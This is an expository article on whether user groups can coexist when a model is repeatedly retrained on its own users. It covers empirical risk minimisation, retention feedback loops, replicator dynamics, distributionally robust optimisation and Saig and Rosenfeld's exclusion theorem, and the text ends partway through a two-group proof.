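# Can user groups coexist under ordinary retraining? Empirical risk minimisation, user retention and worst-group accuracy

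## The feedback loop between a model and its users

Companies often retrain a machine-learning model on data from its current users, which creates a feedback loop. People whom the model serves badly have a reason to leave, and if they do, companies train the next version without their new data. Since at least 2018, researchers have asked whether this loop drives minority groups out of a service or whether groups with different needs can keep sharing one model.

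*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes on minority accents to introduce the problem. In an invented version of this example, the recogniser has 1,000 users, 700 with accent A and 300 with accent B. The company trains it on their recordings, most of which are in accent A, so it understands 97% of requests in accent A and 78% in accent B.

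In the simplest case, each user then stays with a probability equal to the model's accuracy for their group, so 679 speakers of A and 234 speakers of B remain. B's share of the users falls from 30% to 25.6%. The company retrains the model on the remaining 913 people, and B's retention in the next round depends on how its smaller share affects its accuracy. If the accuracy falls, B loses a larger fraction of its speakers and may end up with none. If the accuracy somehow rises as B shrinks, the decline can stop.

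### How realistic is the example?

The accuracy gap between accents has lasted. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The average gap across recognisers ranged from 9 points (Irish English against Standard Southern British) to 26 points (Vietnamese English against Mainstream US English, in readings from *The Little Prince*). The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those two, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points. Even models with strong average scores had large gaps between their best- and worst-served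 accents on *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a test set of role-played customer calls in fourteen English accents.

The evidence that badly served people leave is thinner. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects, and most said that voice technology needed constant adjustment to do even basic things. But all 215 reported using it regularly, so the survey can't show how many people gave up. They also cite Pospisil and colleagues, who found that about 76% of people who think voice assistants involve too much effort and worry will never go back to them. That figure covers only people who already feel this way, and it doesn't compare accents. Individual cases are easy to find. For example, a participant with an African accent in *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of accent bias in AI voice services, abandoned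 a voice assistant after repeated failures.

None of these studies follows a single recogniser as it is repeatedly retrained on its own shrinking or growing set of users. Metzger and colleagues compared systems from different organisations with different training data. There is decent evidence that accuracy is unequal and some evidence that users leave, but the closed loop is still mostly theoretical, and its terms need exact definitions.

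### Groups, shares and losses

The standard way to train a model is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): pick the model with the lowest average loss on the data at hand. With $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a class of candidate models $\mathcal{H}$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad a prediction is, ERM picks

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

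The training examples come from users, each of whom belongs to one of $K$ groups. Group $k$ has its own data distribution, $D_k$, and a *share* $p_k$, the fraction of current users who belong to it. The training data then follow the mixture $D_p = \sum_k p_k D_k$, where $p$ is the list of shares.

Write $\text{acc}_k(h)$ for the accuracy of model $h$ on group $k$. Overall accuracy is the average of these values, weighted by each group's share, and is 91.3% in the example. This weighting is why ERM tends to favour large groups. An extra percentage point of accuracy on A adds 0.7 points to overall accuracy, while an extra point on B adds 0.3, so a model that has to trade accuracy on one accent for accuracy on the other achieves higher overall accuracy by favouring A.

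*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group it serves worst, here 78%. Hashimoto and colleagues take the worst case over all $K$ groups and every round of training, including groups whose members have all left. Counting only the groups still present can give a very different figure. It would jump from 78% to at least 97% when the last speaker of B left, assuming the recogniser had got no worse at A.

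A *retention function* $\nu$ turns the loss that a group receives into the fraction of its users who stay. Hashimoto and colleagues combine it with a number $b_k$ of newcomers per round. If $N_k$ is the number of users in group $k$ and $R_k$ its expected loss, then

$$N_k^{\text{next}} = N_k \, \nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

The recogniser example used $\nu(R) = 1 - R$, with the error rate as the loss and $b_k = 0$. The newcomers in $b_k$ are an *exogenous inflow*, meaning that they arrive at a rate that does not depend on how well the model serves their group. If 100 newcomers join each accent group in the example, there are 779 speakers of A and 334 of B after one round. B's share is then 30.0%, almost unchanged from the start, although the recogniser's error rate on B is still above 20%.

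A *closed population* has no exogenous inflow, so new users can join only in response to the model, for example when a satisfied user brings in a friend.

This analysis makes the simplifying assumption that the distributions $D_k$ never change, so a group can grow or shrink but its members always speak in the same way. But real users adapt, and Liang and Wassink report that people switch dialect and over-articulate to make a recogniser work, which changes the data that the group supplies without changing its share.

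The loop belongs to the wider field of *performative prediction*, which studies models that change the data they later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. In the basic version of the theory, the data depend only on the current model. Here they also depend on who is still using the service, so earlier models continue to affect the data. In performative prediction, a "stable" model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Below, *stable* has the stronger meaning that the shares return to where they were after a small disturbance.

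### The evolutionary prediction game

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, borrow their mathematics from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study competition between species. Groups of users take the place of species, and accuracy takes the place of reproductive success. The *fitness* of group $k$ is the accuracy it can expect when the company trains on the current mixture:

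$$F_k(p) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(p)}[\text{acc}_k(h)].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(p)$ is the training procedure applied to data from $D_p$, and the expectation averages over the random draw of the training set and any randomness in training. The *evolutionary prediction game* is the map from shares to fitnesses, $p \mapsto (F_1(p), \ldots, F_K(p))$. Nobody in this game needs to plan or bargain. The groups affect each other only because they share one model, so a change in A's share changes the model, which changes B's accuracy.

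To get from fitness to movement, suppose that users invite peers from their own group each time the model gets something right, so that invitations bring in new users at rate $F_k$ per existing user. Suppose also that everyone drops out at the same fixed rate $\delta$. Then

$$\frac{dN_k}{dt} = N_k\,(F_k - \delta).$$

Let $\bar{F} = \sum_j p_j F_j$ be the average fitness. The total number of users $N$ grows at rate $\bar{F} - \delta$. Since $p_k = N_k / N$, the growth rate of the share is the group's growth rate minus that of the total, and the drop-out rate cancels:

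$$\frac{dp_k}{dt} = p_k\,(F_k - \bar{F}).$$

This is the *replicator equation*. A group's share grows when its accuracy is above the average and falls when it is below. In the example, $\bar{F} = 0.913$, so A's share grows at a rate of $0.7 \times (0.97 - 0.913) \approx 0.04$ per unit of time, and B's falls at the same rate.

Accuracy affects group shares through recruitment in this derivation and through retention in the recogniser example, but the difference matters little for how the shares behave. With $\nu(R) = 1 - R$ and no inflow, a group's next share is $p_k F_k / \bar{F}$, so shares move in the same direction as under the replicator equation and come to rest at the same points. Saig and Rosenfeld's main results require only, roughly, that shares move towards groups with higher fitness and that the process stops where nobody can gain. The results don't depend on the speed of the process.

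The equation tracks only the groups' proportions, so with $\delta$ cancelled it doesn't show whether the total number of users is growing or shrinking. If $\delta$ were 0.95 in the example, the service would be losing users overall, but the two groups could still settle into steady shares.

### A test for two groups

With two groups the whole game fits on one graph. Let $p$ now stand for A's share alone, so that B's is $1 - p$. The replicator equation becomes

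$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(F_A(p) - F_B(p)\big).$$

While both groups are present, $p(1-p)$ is positive, so the direction in which A's share moves depends only on the sign of $F_A - F_B$. On a plot of that difference against A's share, the share grows wherever the curve is above zero and shrinks wherever it is below.

A point where the difference crosses zero is a *coexistence equilibrium*, with both groups present and neither gaining on the other. The equilibrium is stable if the difference falls through zero as A's share rises. A few extra speakers of A then make A the worse-served group, so its share drops back, and losing a few makes A the better-served group, so its share recovers. If the difference instead rises through zero, the equilibrium is unstable. A few extra speakers of A make the model better for A than for B, which brings in more speakers of A and moves the shares further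 from the equilibrium. Unless the difference crosses zero again further on, this ends in *exclusion*, with one group's share tending to one and the other's to zero. Exclusion also follows from any mixed starting point if the difference never reaches zero.

Saig and Rosenfeld state the same test using a potential function, the integral of $F_A - F_B$ from 0 to A's share. Stable equilibria are its local maxima, and an interior maximum occurs exactly where $F_A - F_B$ changes from positive to negative.

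For an equilibrium to be stable, each group has to do better than the other when it is somewhat rarer than at the equilibrium. In one game that Saig and Rosenfeld construct, an even split is stable, and splits of roughly 20/80 and 80/20 are unstable equilibria. A group that falls to 30% in that game climbs back to half, but one that falls to 10% keeps shrinking until it is gone. A stable equilibrium therefore protects against small shocks, but the crossing alone doesn't determine how large a shock it can absorb.

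### The claim under examination

In appendix B.2 of the June 2025 version of their paper, Saig and Rosenfeld claim that user groups can coexist stably under standard ERM, without an exogenous inflow of users and without compromising worst-group accuracy. They are responding to Hashimoto and colleagues, who showed that ERM can destabilise even a state in which the groups are equal in size and equally well served.

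The word "can" makes this a claim only about possibility. The abstract of the published version of *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (NeurIPS 2025) likewise says that coexistence "becomes possible" under realistic constraints. A single example is enough to prove such a claim, but it doesn't show how often coexistence happens in deployed systems.

A split is stable only if it passes the test above, with $F_A - F_B$ falling through zero. Equal accuracy for both groups is not enough, since $F_A - F_B$ may be rising at that split.

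The claim is stronger because no new users join. A group that receives newcomers every round, however bad the model's predictions for it are, can never vanish completely. In a closed population, a group's survival depends only on how its own members respond to the model.

"Standard ERM" excludes methods that give some groups extra weight or that anticipate how users will react. It still covers everything from a textbook ideal to ordinary practice, and whether groups can coexist depends on where in that range the training falls. In the ideal, *exact minimisation*, the learner finds the model in its class with the lowest true error on the current population. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that groups with different best models cannot stably coexist under exact minimisation. Any stable coexistence between such groups must therefore come from the ways in which real training falls short of the ideal.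 These include limited data, memorising wrong labels, and using a *surrogate loss*, which replaces the error rate because it is easier to minimise.

When fitness is simply accuracy, every group present at a coexistence equilibrium has the same accuracy, because otherwise the shares would still be changing. The worst-served group present therefore does exactly as well as the average. This follows from the definition of equilibrium and holds even if the shared accuracy is low. The accuracies can differ if one group is more patient than the other, because the shares then settle at a point where the two groups are not served equally well. Whether coexistence compromises worst-group accuracy depends on the comparison. One comparison is with the accuracy each group would get as the only group, and coexistence that beats this for every group is *mutualistic*. Another is with the accuracy a different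 training method would give the worst-served group. The answer also depends on whether people who have already left still count. Saig and Rosenfeld warn that, in their setting, a service whose current users all get equally good predictions may look fair only because it drove some groups away earlier.

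## What a steady inflow of new users does

The stability guarantee that Saig and Rosenfeld set their claim against relies, in their words, on a "strong, balanced influx of new users". It comes from Hashimoto and colleagues, whose model adds $b_k$ newcomers each round to the users that group $k$ retains. A group stops growing or shrinking when newcomers exactly replace the people who leave, so that $N_k(1-\nu(R_k)) = b_k$. Dividing by $N_k$ gives

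$$1 - \nu(R_k) = \frac{b_k}{N_k}.$$

At such a resting point, the fraction of the group that leaves each round equals the fraction that has just arrived. If 1,000 people join every round and 80% of members stay, the group settles at 5,000 users, and a fifth of them are new.

### When an even split falls apart

Hashimoto and colleagues test ERM under favourable conditions. All $K$ groups have the same size and the same loss $R$, and the learner finds the model with the lowest true expected loss, so sampling noise plays no part. They then change the group sizes slightly and work out whether a round of retention and retraining shrinks the change or enlarges it. In general this depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps a small change in group sizes to the change one round later. The resting point is unstable if any of them is above 1 in absolute value. For equal groups and a strongly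 convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere, so that there is a single best model), the condition for instability simplifies to

$$\lambda_{\max}\big(G H^{-1} G^{\top}\big) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{|\nu'(R)|}.$$

Each row of $G$ is the gradient of one group's expected loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall loss. The left side measures how much the groups' losses change when the learner retrains after a small change in shares. It is large when the groups' gradients point in opposite directions. On the right, $|\nu'(R)|$ is how sharply users react to extra loss, so the split is easier to upset when they react more sharply.

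As an example of the condition, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$. Users in group A need the value $-1$ and users in group B need $+1$. The loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the value a user needs, and the retention function is $\nu(R) = e^{-R}$. When the groups are the same size, the best $\theta$ is 0, so every user has a loss of 1 and about 37% of users stay each round.

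At $\theta = 0$ the gradients of the two losses are $2$ and $-2$. The second derivative of the overall loss is 2, so $H^{-1} = 1/2$. (Hashimoto and colleagues print 1/2 as the Hessian itself, but their result uses it as the inverse.) The matrix on the left is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose largest eigenvalue is 4. The threshold on the right is $2(1-e^{-1})/e^{-1} = 2(e-1) \approx 3.44$. Since 4 is larger, the even split is unstable, even though both groups start with the same size, the same loss and the same number of newcomers.

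With absolute distance instead of squared distance, the best $\theta$ is the median, which jumps to $-1$ as soon as A has any majority. No retention function can then stabilise an even split.

### What the newcomers contribute

The threshold is proportional to $1-\nu(R)$, which at a resting point equals $b_k/N_k$, the fraction of group $k$ that newcomers replace every round.

To see why, suppose A's share rises from 50% to 51% in the squared-loss example. Retraining moves $\theta$ to $-0.02$, which lowers A's loss to 0.96 and raises B's to 1.04. A now keeps 38.3% of its users and B keeps 35.3%. A's share of the remaining users is 53%, so the gap from an even split has tripled.

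With no newcomers, the people who stay are the whole population, and A's share goes from 51% to 53%, 59%, 75% and 95% in four rounds. With a steady inflow, the people who stay make up only 37% of the next round's users, and the other 63% are newcomers, half A and half B. A's share is then about 51.1%, so its lead over B grows by 10% in that round instead of tripling.

The same reasoning works for any number of equal groups. If a small gap grows by a factor $g$ among the people who stay, the newcomers dilute it and the overall factor is $\nu(R)\,g$. In the example this is $0.37 \times 3 \approx 1.10$. The split is stable when $\nu(R)\,g$ is below 1, which is the condition of Hashimoto and colleagues rearranged, with

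$$g = 1 + \frac{|\nu'(R)|}{K\,\nu(R)}\,\lambda_{\max}\big(G H^{-1} G^{\top}\big).$$

Without an inflow, nothing dilutes the gap, and the split is unstable whenever $g$ is above 1. Under exact minimisation of a strongly convex loss, $g$ is at least 1 because the eigenvalue in the formula is never negative. Any conflict between the groups at the shared model therefore makes an even split unstable in a closed population.

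In this model, a service can't protect a minority by recruiting more people from every group, because this does not make the even split more stable. Doubling $b_k$ for both groups doubles the size at which they settle, but newcomers still make up 63% of each. That fraction changes only if retention does. If every user in the example also had a 20% chance of leaving for some unrelated reason, retention would drop to 29%, and the gap would shrink by about 12% per round. The even split would then be stable because newcomers would make up more of each group.

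A steady inflow also doesn't guarantee a group a steady share. As A's share rises in the original example, its loss approaches zero and almost all of its users stay, so A keeps growing. B's loss approaches 4, and fewer than 2% of its users stay. New users keep B from disappearing, but its share of all users still tends to zero.

### Robust training when the groups are unknown

ERM fails here because it weights groups by size. If the service knew who belonged to which group, it could minimise the highest group loss directly. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the service doesn't know group membership or even the number of groups. They use *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which trains the model to do well on the worst of many reweighted versions of the current data.

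Let $P$ be the distribution of the current users' data. A reweighted version $Q$ gives each example a weight $w = dQ/dP$, and the weights average 1. The chi-square divergence measures how uneven they are:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big].$$

The robust loss is the highest expected loss over all versions within a distance $r$ of the data:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)], \qquad r = \Big(\frac{1}{p_{\min}}-1\Big)^2.$$

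Here $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the smallest group's share, and the service has to guess this bound. The radius is large enough that the reweighted versions include the data of any single group with at least that share. The robust loss is therefore at least as high as each such group's loss, so a model with a low robust loss serves all of these groups reasonably well.

The radius is larger than necessary, since $1/p_{\min}-1$ would be enough to include every group. For $p_{\min} = 0.2$, that would be 4, but the formula gives 16. With a radius of 16, the worst-case distribution can put all its weight on the hardest 6% of examples, although the smallest group makes up at least 20%. This makes the bound looser, particularly when some members of a well-served group have very high losses.

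Searching over all reweightings looks hard, but an equivalent "dual" form turns it into a search for one number:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+r}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta\Big\}.$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero, so examples with a loss below $\eta$ contribute nothing, and each of the rest contributes the square of its excess over $\eta$. (The original paper has an extra factor of 2 in front of $r$, which doesn't match its own definition of the divergence.) In practice the service can fix $\eta$, train the model by ordinary gradient descent on the squared excess, and repeat with other values of $\eta$.

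In the squared-loss example, suppose A has 90% of the users. ERM sets $\theta = -0.8$, which keeps 96% of A and 4% of B. DRO with $p_{\min} = 0.1$ sets $\theta = 0$, which keeps 37% of each. B is much better off, but the service keeps 37% of its users overall, compared with 87% under ERM.

The method cannot reliably distinguish a badly served minority from bad data, because both appear as high-loss examples. An attacker who adds such examples can shift the model towards fitting them. Hashimoto and colleagues also call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the examples it emphasises may not match the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

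### What the guarantee needs

A low robust loss protects the groups in one round of training. To protect them in later rounds, it also has to keep every share above $p_{\min}$, because a group that falls below the floor may no longer fit inside the radius. Proposition 4 in the paper gives conditions under which this works:

- every group's current share is above $p_{\min}$;
- every group's share of the newcomers, $b_k/\sum_j b_j$, is also above $p_{\min}$;
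- every group's retention is below some ceiling $\nu_{\max}$;
- the total number of users $N$ is at most $\sum_j b_j/(1-\nu_{\max})$.

Group $k$ then stays above the floor in the next round as long as

$$\nu(R_k) \ge 1 - \frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\,b_k}{p_{\min}\sum_j b_j}.$$

Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of newcomers, each group's share of users must stay above a floor of 20%, and retention has a ceiling of 90%. Each group then needs a retention of at least 75%. If the robust loss stays low enough in every round, all groups meet this requirement. Unlike the ERM analysis, this result doesn't assume that a fair resting point exists. But the service would have to know the retention function and the arrival rates to check the condition, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify in practice.

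The second and fourth conditions depend directly on the inflow. The second is the "balanced" part of Saig and Rosenfeld's description, although it only requires enough newcomers from each group, not an even split. The fourth is the "strong" part, since it requires newcomers to make up at least a fraction $1-\nu_{\max}$ of the population. With $b_k = 0$ for every group, the second condition becomes zero divided by zero and the fourth allows no users, so the proposition does not apply to a closed population.

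An earlier step in its proof shows what would be left. Before the ceiling enters, the requirement for group $k$ is

$$\nu(R_k) \ge \sum_j p_j\,\nu(R_j) - \frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{b_k}{p_{\min}} - \sum_j b_j\Big).$$

The first term on the right is the average retention over all users, and the second is an allowance from newcomers. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 newcomers per group and a floor of 20%. The allowance is then $(500-200)/1000 = 0.3$, so a group at the floor can have a retention rate 30 points below the average without losing share. With no inflow the allowance is zero, and a group at the floor needs at least average retention to keep its share.

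Even with a limit on the worst group's loss, the minority could do worse than the majority, and in a closed population its share would then fall every round. DRO prevents this when it gives all groups the same loss, as in the squared-loss example, but it then leaves the shares unchanged. If a disturbance moves the split from 50/50 to 60/40, it stays at 60/40, so the even split isn't stable. With an inflow, evenly split newcomers close 63% of the gap to an even split in each round.

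The table shows what happens to a small gap from an even split in this example.

| Training | Closed population | Equal inflow to both groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | triples each round | grows by 10% each round |
| DRO | stays the same | shrinks by 63% each round |

The robust model stops the gap from growing, and the newcomers close it.

### The experiments of 2018

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with two groups of points in the plane, each drawn from a different Gaussian distribution. One straight boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone does no better than chance on the other. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 new users per round, and users stayed with a probability equal to the model's accuracy on their group.

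Under ERM, chance differences between the samples eventually skewed the model towards one group, and in most runs accuracy on the other group collapsed after about 300 rounds. DRO kept it at about 80%. When the minority group made up only 1% of the data, the DRO model's accuracy on that group was still about 75%.

The ERM collapse happened despite a large and perfectly balanced inflow. The losing group couldn't run out of users. At 50% accuracy and with 1,000 newcomers per round, it would level off at about 2,000. It became a tiny minority because the favoured group kept nearly all its users and grew far larger.

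The second experiment used human judgements of an autocomplete system. The researchers trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, of which 10% to 90% were in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with a model's help. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The experiment included 1,000 of these tasks, 50 for each combination of model and dialect.

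With DRO, the minority's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority. Retention here is the fraction of "yes" answers, so it measures what people said after one short task. The researchers assigned workers a dialect whether or not they spoke it. They also simulated the long-run dynamics by interpolating the survey results between the tested mixtures and feeding them into their equations, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

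Under DRO, the minority was more satisfied than the majority, which doesn't fit the model neatly. Workers' comments suggested that they valued correct completions of slang more than correct completions of common words, so the training loss was an imperfect predictor of whether people would stay.

### Does repeated robust training settle down?

Shares can keep changing even when each stays above a floor. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) proved that repeated DRO converges if the robust loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if both the data and the worst-case reweighting change only slightly when the model does.

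They also ran a simulation in which 20% of the data came from a minority group. In the version where people responded least to the model, DRO raised accuracy on the minority from 54% under ERM to 67%, but lowered accuracy on the majority from 89% to 69%. Overall accuracy was 15 points lower under DRO. People in this simulation responded by changing their features, and nobody left, so it doesn't test whether DRO keeps a minority in the service.

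Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, object that the conditions for convergence are demanding and that Hashimoto and colleagues gave no convergence guarantee. In their example, repeated DRO alternates forever between $\theta = 0.2$ and $\theta = -0.2$. The example is weaker than it looks because the learner fits each new model to a fixed set of worst-case weights. If it chose the model and the worst case jointly, as DRO's definition requires, it would immediately pick $\theta = 0$ and stay there.

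Their own method adds a penalty on squared group losses or gives more weight to groups that had high losses in the previous round. Their proof that it converges requires that any two starting populations would become more alike if the same model stayed in place. A closed population can't satisfy this. If one service has only speakers of accent A and another has only speakers of accent B, no amount of retention will make their users more alike, but newcomers from both groups would.

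Their simulation of user retention also includes some of the effects of an inflow. No group can fall below 2% of the users, and about half of a group's next share depends only on the latest losses, however small the group has become. So even this recent work on robust alternatives doesn't show what happens when a group's survival depends only on how its own users respond.

### Arrivals, departures and fairness criteria

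A service that does know people's groups can impose a fairness criterion directly. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied what this does to the shares over time, with the same kind of constant arrivals and loss-dependent departures. Their decision maker classifies people by whether a score passes a threshold, which can differ between two groups. In each round it minimises the average loss subject to one of four criteria:

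- the same threshold for both groups;
- equal false positive rates;
- equal rates of positive decisions;
- equal loss.

Under each of the first three, a group that gains share also gains retention. If the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and one has a higher retention rate, the difference between them widens every round. Retention rates eventually settle at some $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$, and the ratio of group sizes approaches

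$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} \to \frac{b_A}{b_B}\cdot\frac{1-\nu_B}{1-\nu_A}.$$

With equal arrivals and retention rates of 90% and 60%, A ends up four times as large as B. The inflow keeps B from disappearing, but three reasonable definitions of fairness do not stop it from becoming a small minority. Zhang and colleagues also found in simulations that one group could dominate even when more people from the other group were arriving. They give conditions under which the decline speeds up when decisions gradually change the groups' features.

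Equal loss works because loss drives people away in this model. Groups with equal loss have equal retention rates, so the ratio of their sizes approaches the ratio of arrivals, $b_A/b_B$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness criterion has to equalise whatever makes people leave, which a service may not know.

It also has to account for what makes people join. Zhang and colleagues consider a version in which only some of the potential newcomers sign up, depending on how the model treats their group. If $a_k$ is the fraction that joins, group $k$ settles at

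$$N_k = \frac{b_k\,a_k}{1-\nu_k}.$$

To keep the groups in proportion to their potential arrivals, the service now has to equalise $a_k/(1-\nu_k)$ across groups. Suppose 80% of A's potential newcomers join but only 40% of B's, perhaps because A has a higher approval rate. If equal loss gives both groups 50% retention, A ends up twice as large as B relative to their potential arrivals. B would need 75% retention to match A. Equal loss is still enough if joining also depends only on loss, in the same way for both groups.

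The result changes again if existing users invite the new ones, as in Saig and Rosenfeld's derivation of the replicator equation. Each group's arrivals are then proportional to its current size, so there is no outside ratio $b_A/b_B$ for the groups to return to. If the groups have equal loss, they grow at the same rate and keep whatever split they have, whether 50/50 or 99/1. In the two-group test, $F_A - F_B$ is then zero at every split and never falls through zero, so no split is stable.

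## Why exact error minimisation drives groups out

In a closed population, a group keeps its share only if the model works at least as well for that group as for the average user. The easiest case to analyse is one in which a company trains a model once and never updates it.

### Training once

Each group's accuracy then stays constant, at 97% for accent A and 78% for accent B in the recogniser example. If users stay with a probability equal to their group's accuracy, the ratio of A speakers to B speakers grows by a factor of $0.97/0.78 \approx 1.24$ every round. A's share rises from 70% to 95.4% in ten rounds and continues towards 100%.

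Saig and Rosenfeld prove that only the groups with the highest accuracy under the original model survive in the long run, whatever their initial size. If a third accent made up 1% of the service's users and the recogniser understood 98% of its requests, its speakers would overtake A after about 415 rounds and eventually become the only users. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, in which a species with even a slight advantage displaces others that live on the same resource.

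Meanwhile, the company's average accuracy over current users rises from 91.3% to 96.1% in those first ten rounds. The model has not changed, and the average rises because many of the people it served badly have left.

A retrained model could serve B better, but it has to fit a population in which B is smaller than before.

### What Theorem 1 claims

Now suppose that the company retrains continually by exact minimisation, so it always deploys the most accurate model in its class for the current users. If no two groups have the same best model, Saig and Rosenfeld's Theorem 1 makes four claims:

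- overall accuracy never falls over time;
- at least one stable equilibrium exists, and there may be several;
- every stable equilibrium contains a single group;
- equilibria with several groups may exist, but they are unstable.

The proof follows one quantity, the highest overall accuracy that any model can reach on the current mixture.

### The proof

Start with a single model $h$, whose overall accuracy is

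$$\text{acc}_p(h) = \sum_k p_k\,\text{acc}_k(h).$$

For a fixed model, the group accuracies are constants, so this is linear in the shares. With two groups, its plot against A's share is a straight line.

Now suppose the company can choose between two recognisers. The first is 97% accurate on A and 78% on B, and the second is 82% accurate on A and 94% on B. If $p$ is A's share of users, their overall accuracies are $0.78 + 0.19p$ and $0.94 - 0.12p$, which are equal when $p$ is about 52%. The company deploys the second recogniser below that share and the first above it, so the best available accuracy is V-shaped as $p$ varies. It is 94% when everyone speaks B, falls to 88% at the crossing point, and rises to 97% when everyone speaks A.

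A larger class of models adds more lines, and the best available accuracy is always the highest of them:

$$V(p) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_k p_k\,\text{acc}_k(h).$$

A maximum of linear functions is *convex*, which means that for any two mixtures $p$ and $q$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q) \le \lambda V(p) + (1-\lambda) V(q).$$

The left side is the accuracy of one company that serves two populations with a single model. The right side is the average accuracy of two companies that serve one population each. The two companies could both use the single company's model, so their average accuracy is at least as high.

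The next step connects $V$ to fitness. Let $h_p$ be the best model for mixture $p$, so that $F_k(p) = \text{acc}_k(h_p)$. If the shares change to $q$ and the company keeps $h_p$, its accuracy follows the straight line for $h_p$. A better model may exist for $q$, so

$$V(q) \ge \sum_k q_k F_k(p) = V(p) + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,F_k(p).$$

The line for $h_p$ therefore touches $V$ at $p$ and lies on or below it everywhere else. Where $V$ is smooth, the line is tangent to $V$, and the gradient of $V$ is the list of group accuracies. With two groups, the slope of $V$ is $F_A - F_B$, and its sign determines which way the shares move. At 70/30 in the recogniser example, the slope is 0.19, so increasing the share of A speakers by one percentage point raises the best overall accuracy by about 0.19 points.

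The shares therefore move uphill on $V$. Under the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_k F_k \frac{dp_k}{dt} = \sum_k p_k\,(F_k - \bar{F})^2 \ge 0.$$

The right side is the variance of group accuracy across users, so $V$ rises until all the groups present have the same accuracy. $V$ is therefore a potential function like the one in the two-group test, but it works for any number of groups.

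The climb doesn't depend on the changes being small. If users respond in one large round and the shares move from $p$ to $q$, then

$$V(q) \ge \sum_k q_k F_k(p) \ge \sum_k p_k F_k(p) = V(p).$$

The second inequality holds because the mix of users shifts towards the better-served groups, which raises the old model's average accuracy. The first holds because retraining on the new mix cannot lower average accuracy.

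No mixture of different groups is a stable equilibrium, so the shares can only settle at the edges. If a mixture were stable, the shares would climb back to it after any small disturbance, so $V$ would have to be lower at every nearby mixture. But $V$ is convex, so its average at two points equally far from the mixture in opposite directions is at least its value at the mixture itself, which means $V$ can't be lower at both points.

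### A flat valley floor

$V$ can have straight stretches even when the best models differ, although Saig and Rosenfeld state in their proof sketch that different best models make it strictly convex, which would rule such stretches out. Suppose the company also has a compromise recogniser that understands 88.5% of requests in either accent. It is the best choice when A's share is between about 46% and 55%, and $V$ is flat over that range. Both groups then have equal accuracy, so the shares stay where they are.

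The conclusion about stability still holds. If a disturbance moves the split from 50/50 to 52/48, nothing moves it back, and if further disturbances happen to push A's share past 55%, retraining drives the other group out. But a flat stretch can delay exclusion for a long time, and the service may look stable during that time.

With three groups, the dynamics are two-dimensional. In an example by Saig and Rosenfeld, the replicator equation has seven rest points. The three with only one group each are stable. The other four are unstable, including three with two groups each and one with all three.

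### Which group wins?

The majority doesn't always win, because the outcome depends on which side of the lowest point of $V$ the shares start from, and that point need not be at 50%. If every model in the class does better on B than on A, $V$ rises towards B everywhere, and B takes over even if it starts with 1% of the users.

The surviving group also may not be the one the company could serve best. Suppose the service could reach 99% accuracy with only B users and 97% with only A users, but its overall accuracy is lowest when A makes up 40% of users. A service that starts at 70% A ends up with only A. To reach 99% with only B, it would first have to lose accuracy as A's share fell to 40%.

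The worst-served group present does best at the valley floor, so ordinary retraining moves away from the split that serves that group best.

### A swapping argument for two groups

For two groups, Saig and Rosenfeld also prove without calculus that a group's accuracy can't fall when its share rises.

Let $p$ and $p'$ be two possible shares for A, with $p < p'$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the accuracies on A and B of the best model at $p$, and $a'$ and $b'$ those of the best model at $p'$. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own share, so

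$$pa + (1-p)b \ge pa' + (1-p)b',$$

$$p'a' + (1-p')b' \ge p'a + (1-p')b.$$

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by $p' - p$ gives

$$a' - a \ge b' - b.$$

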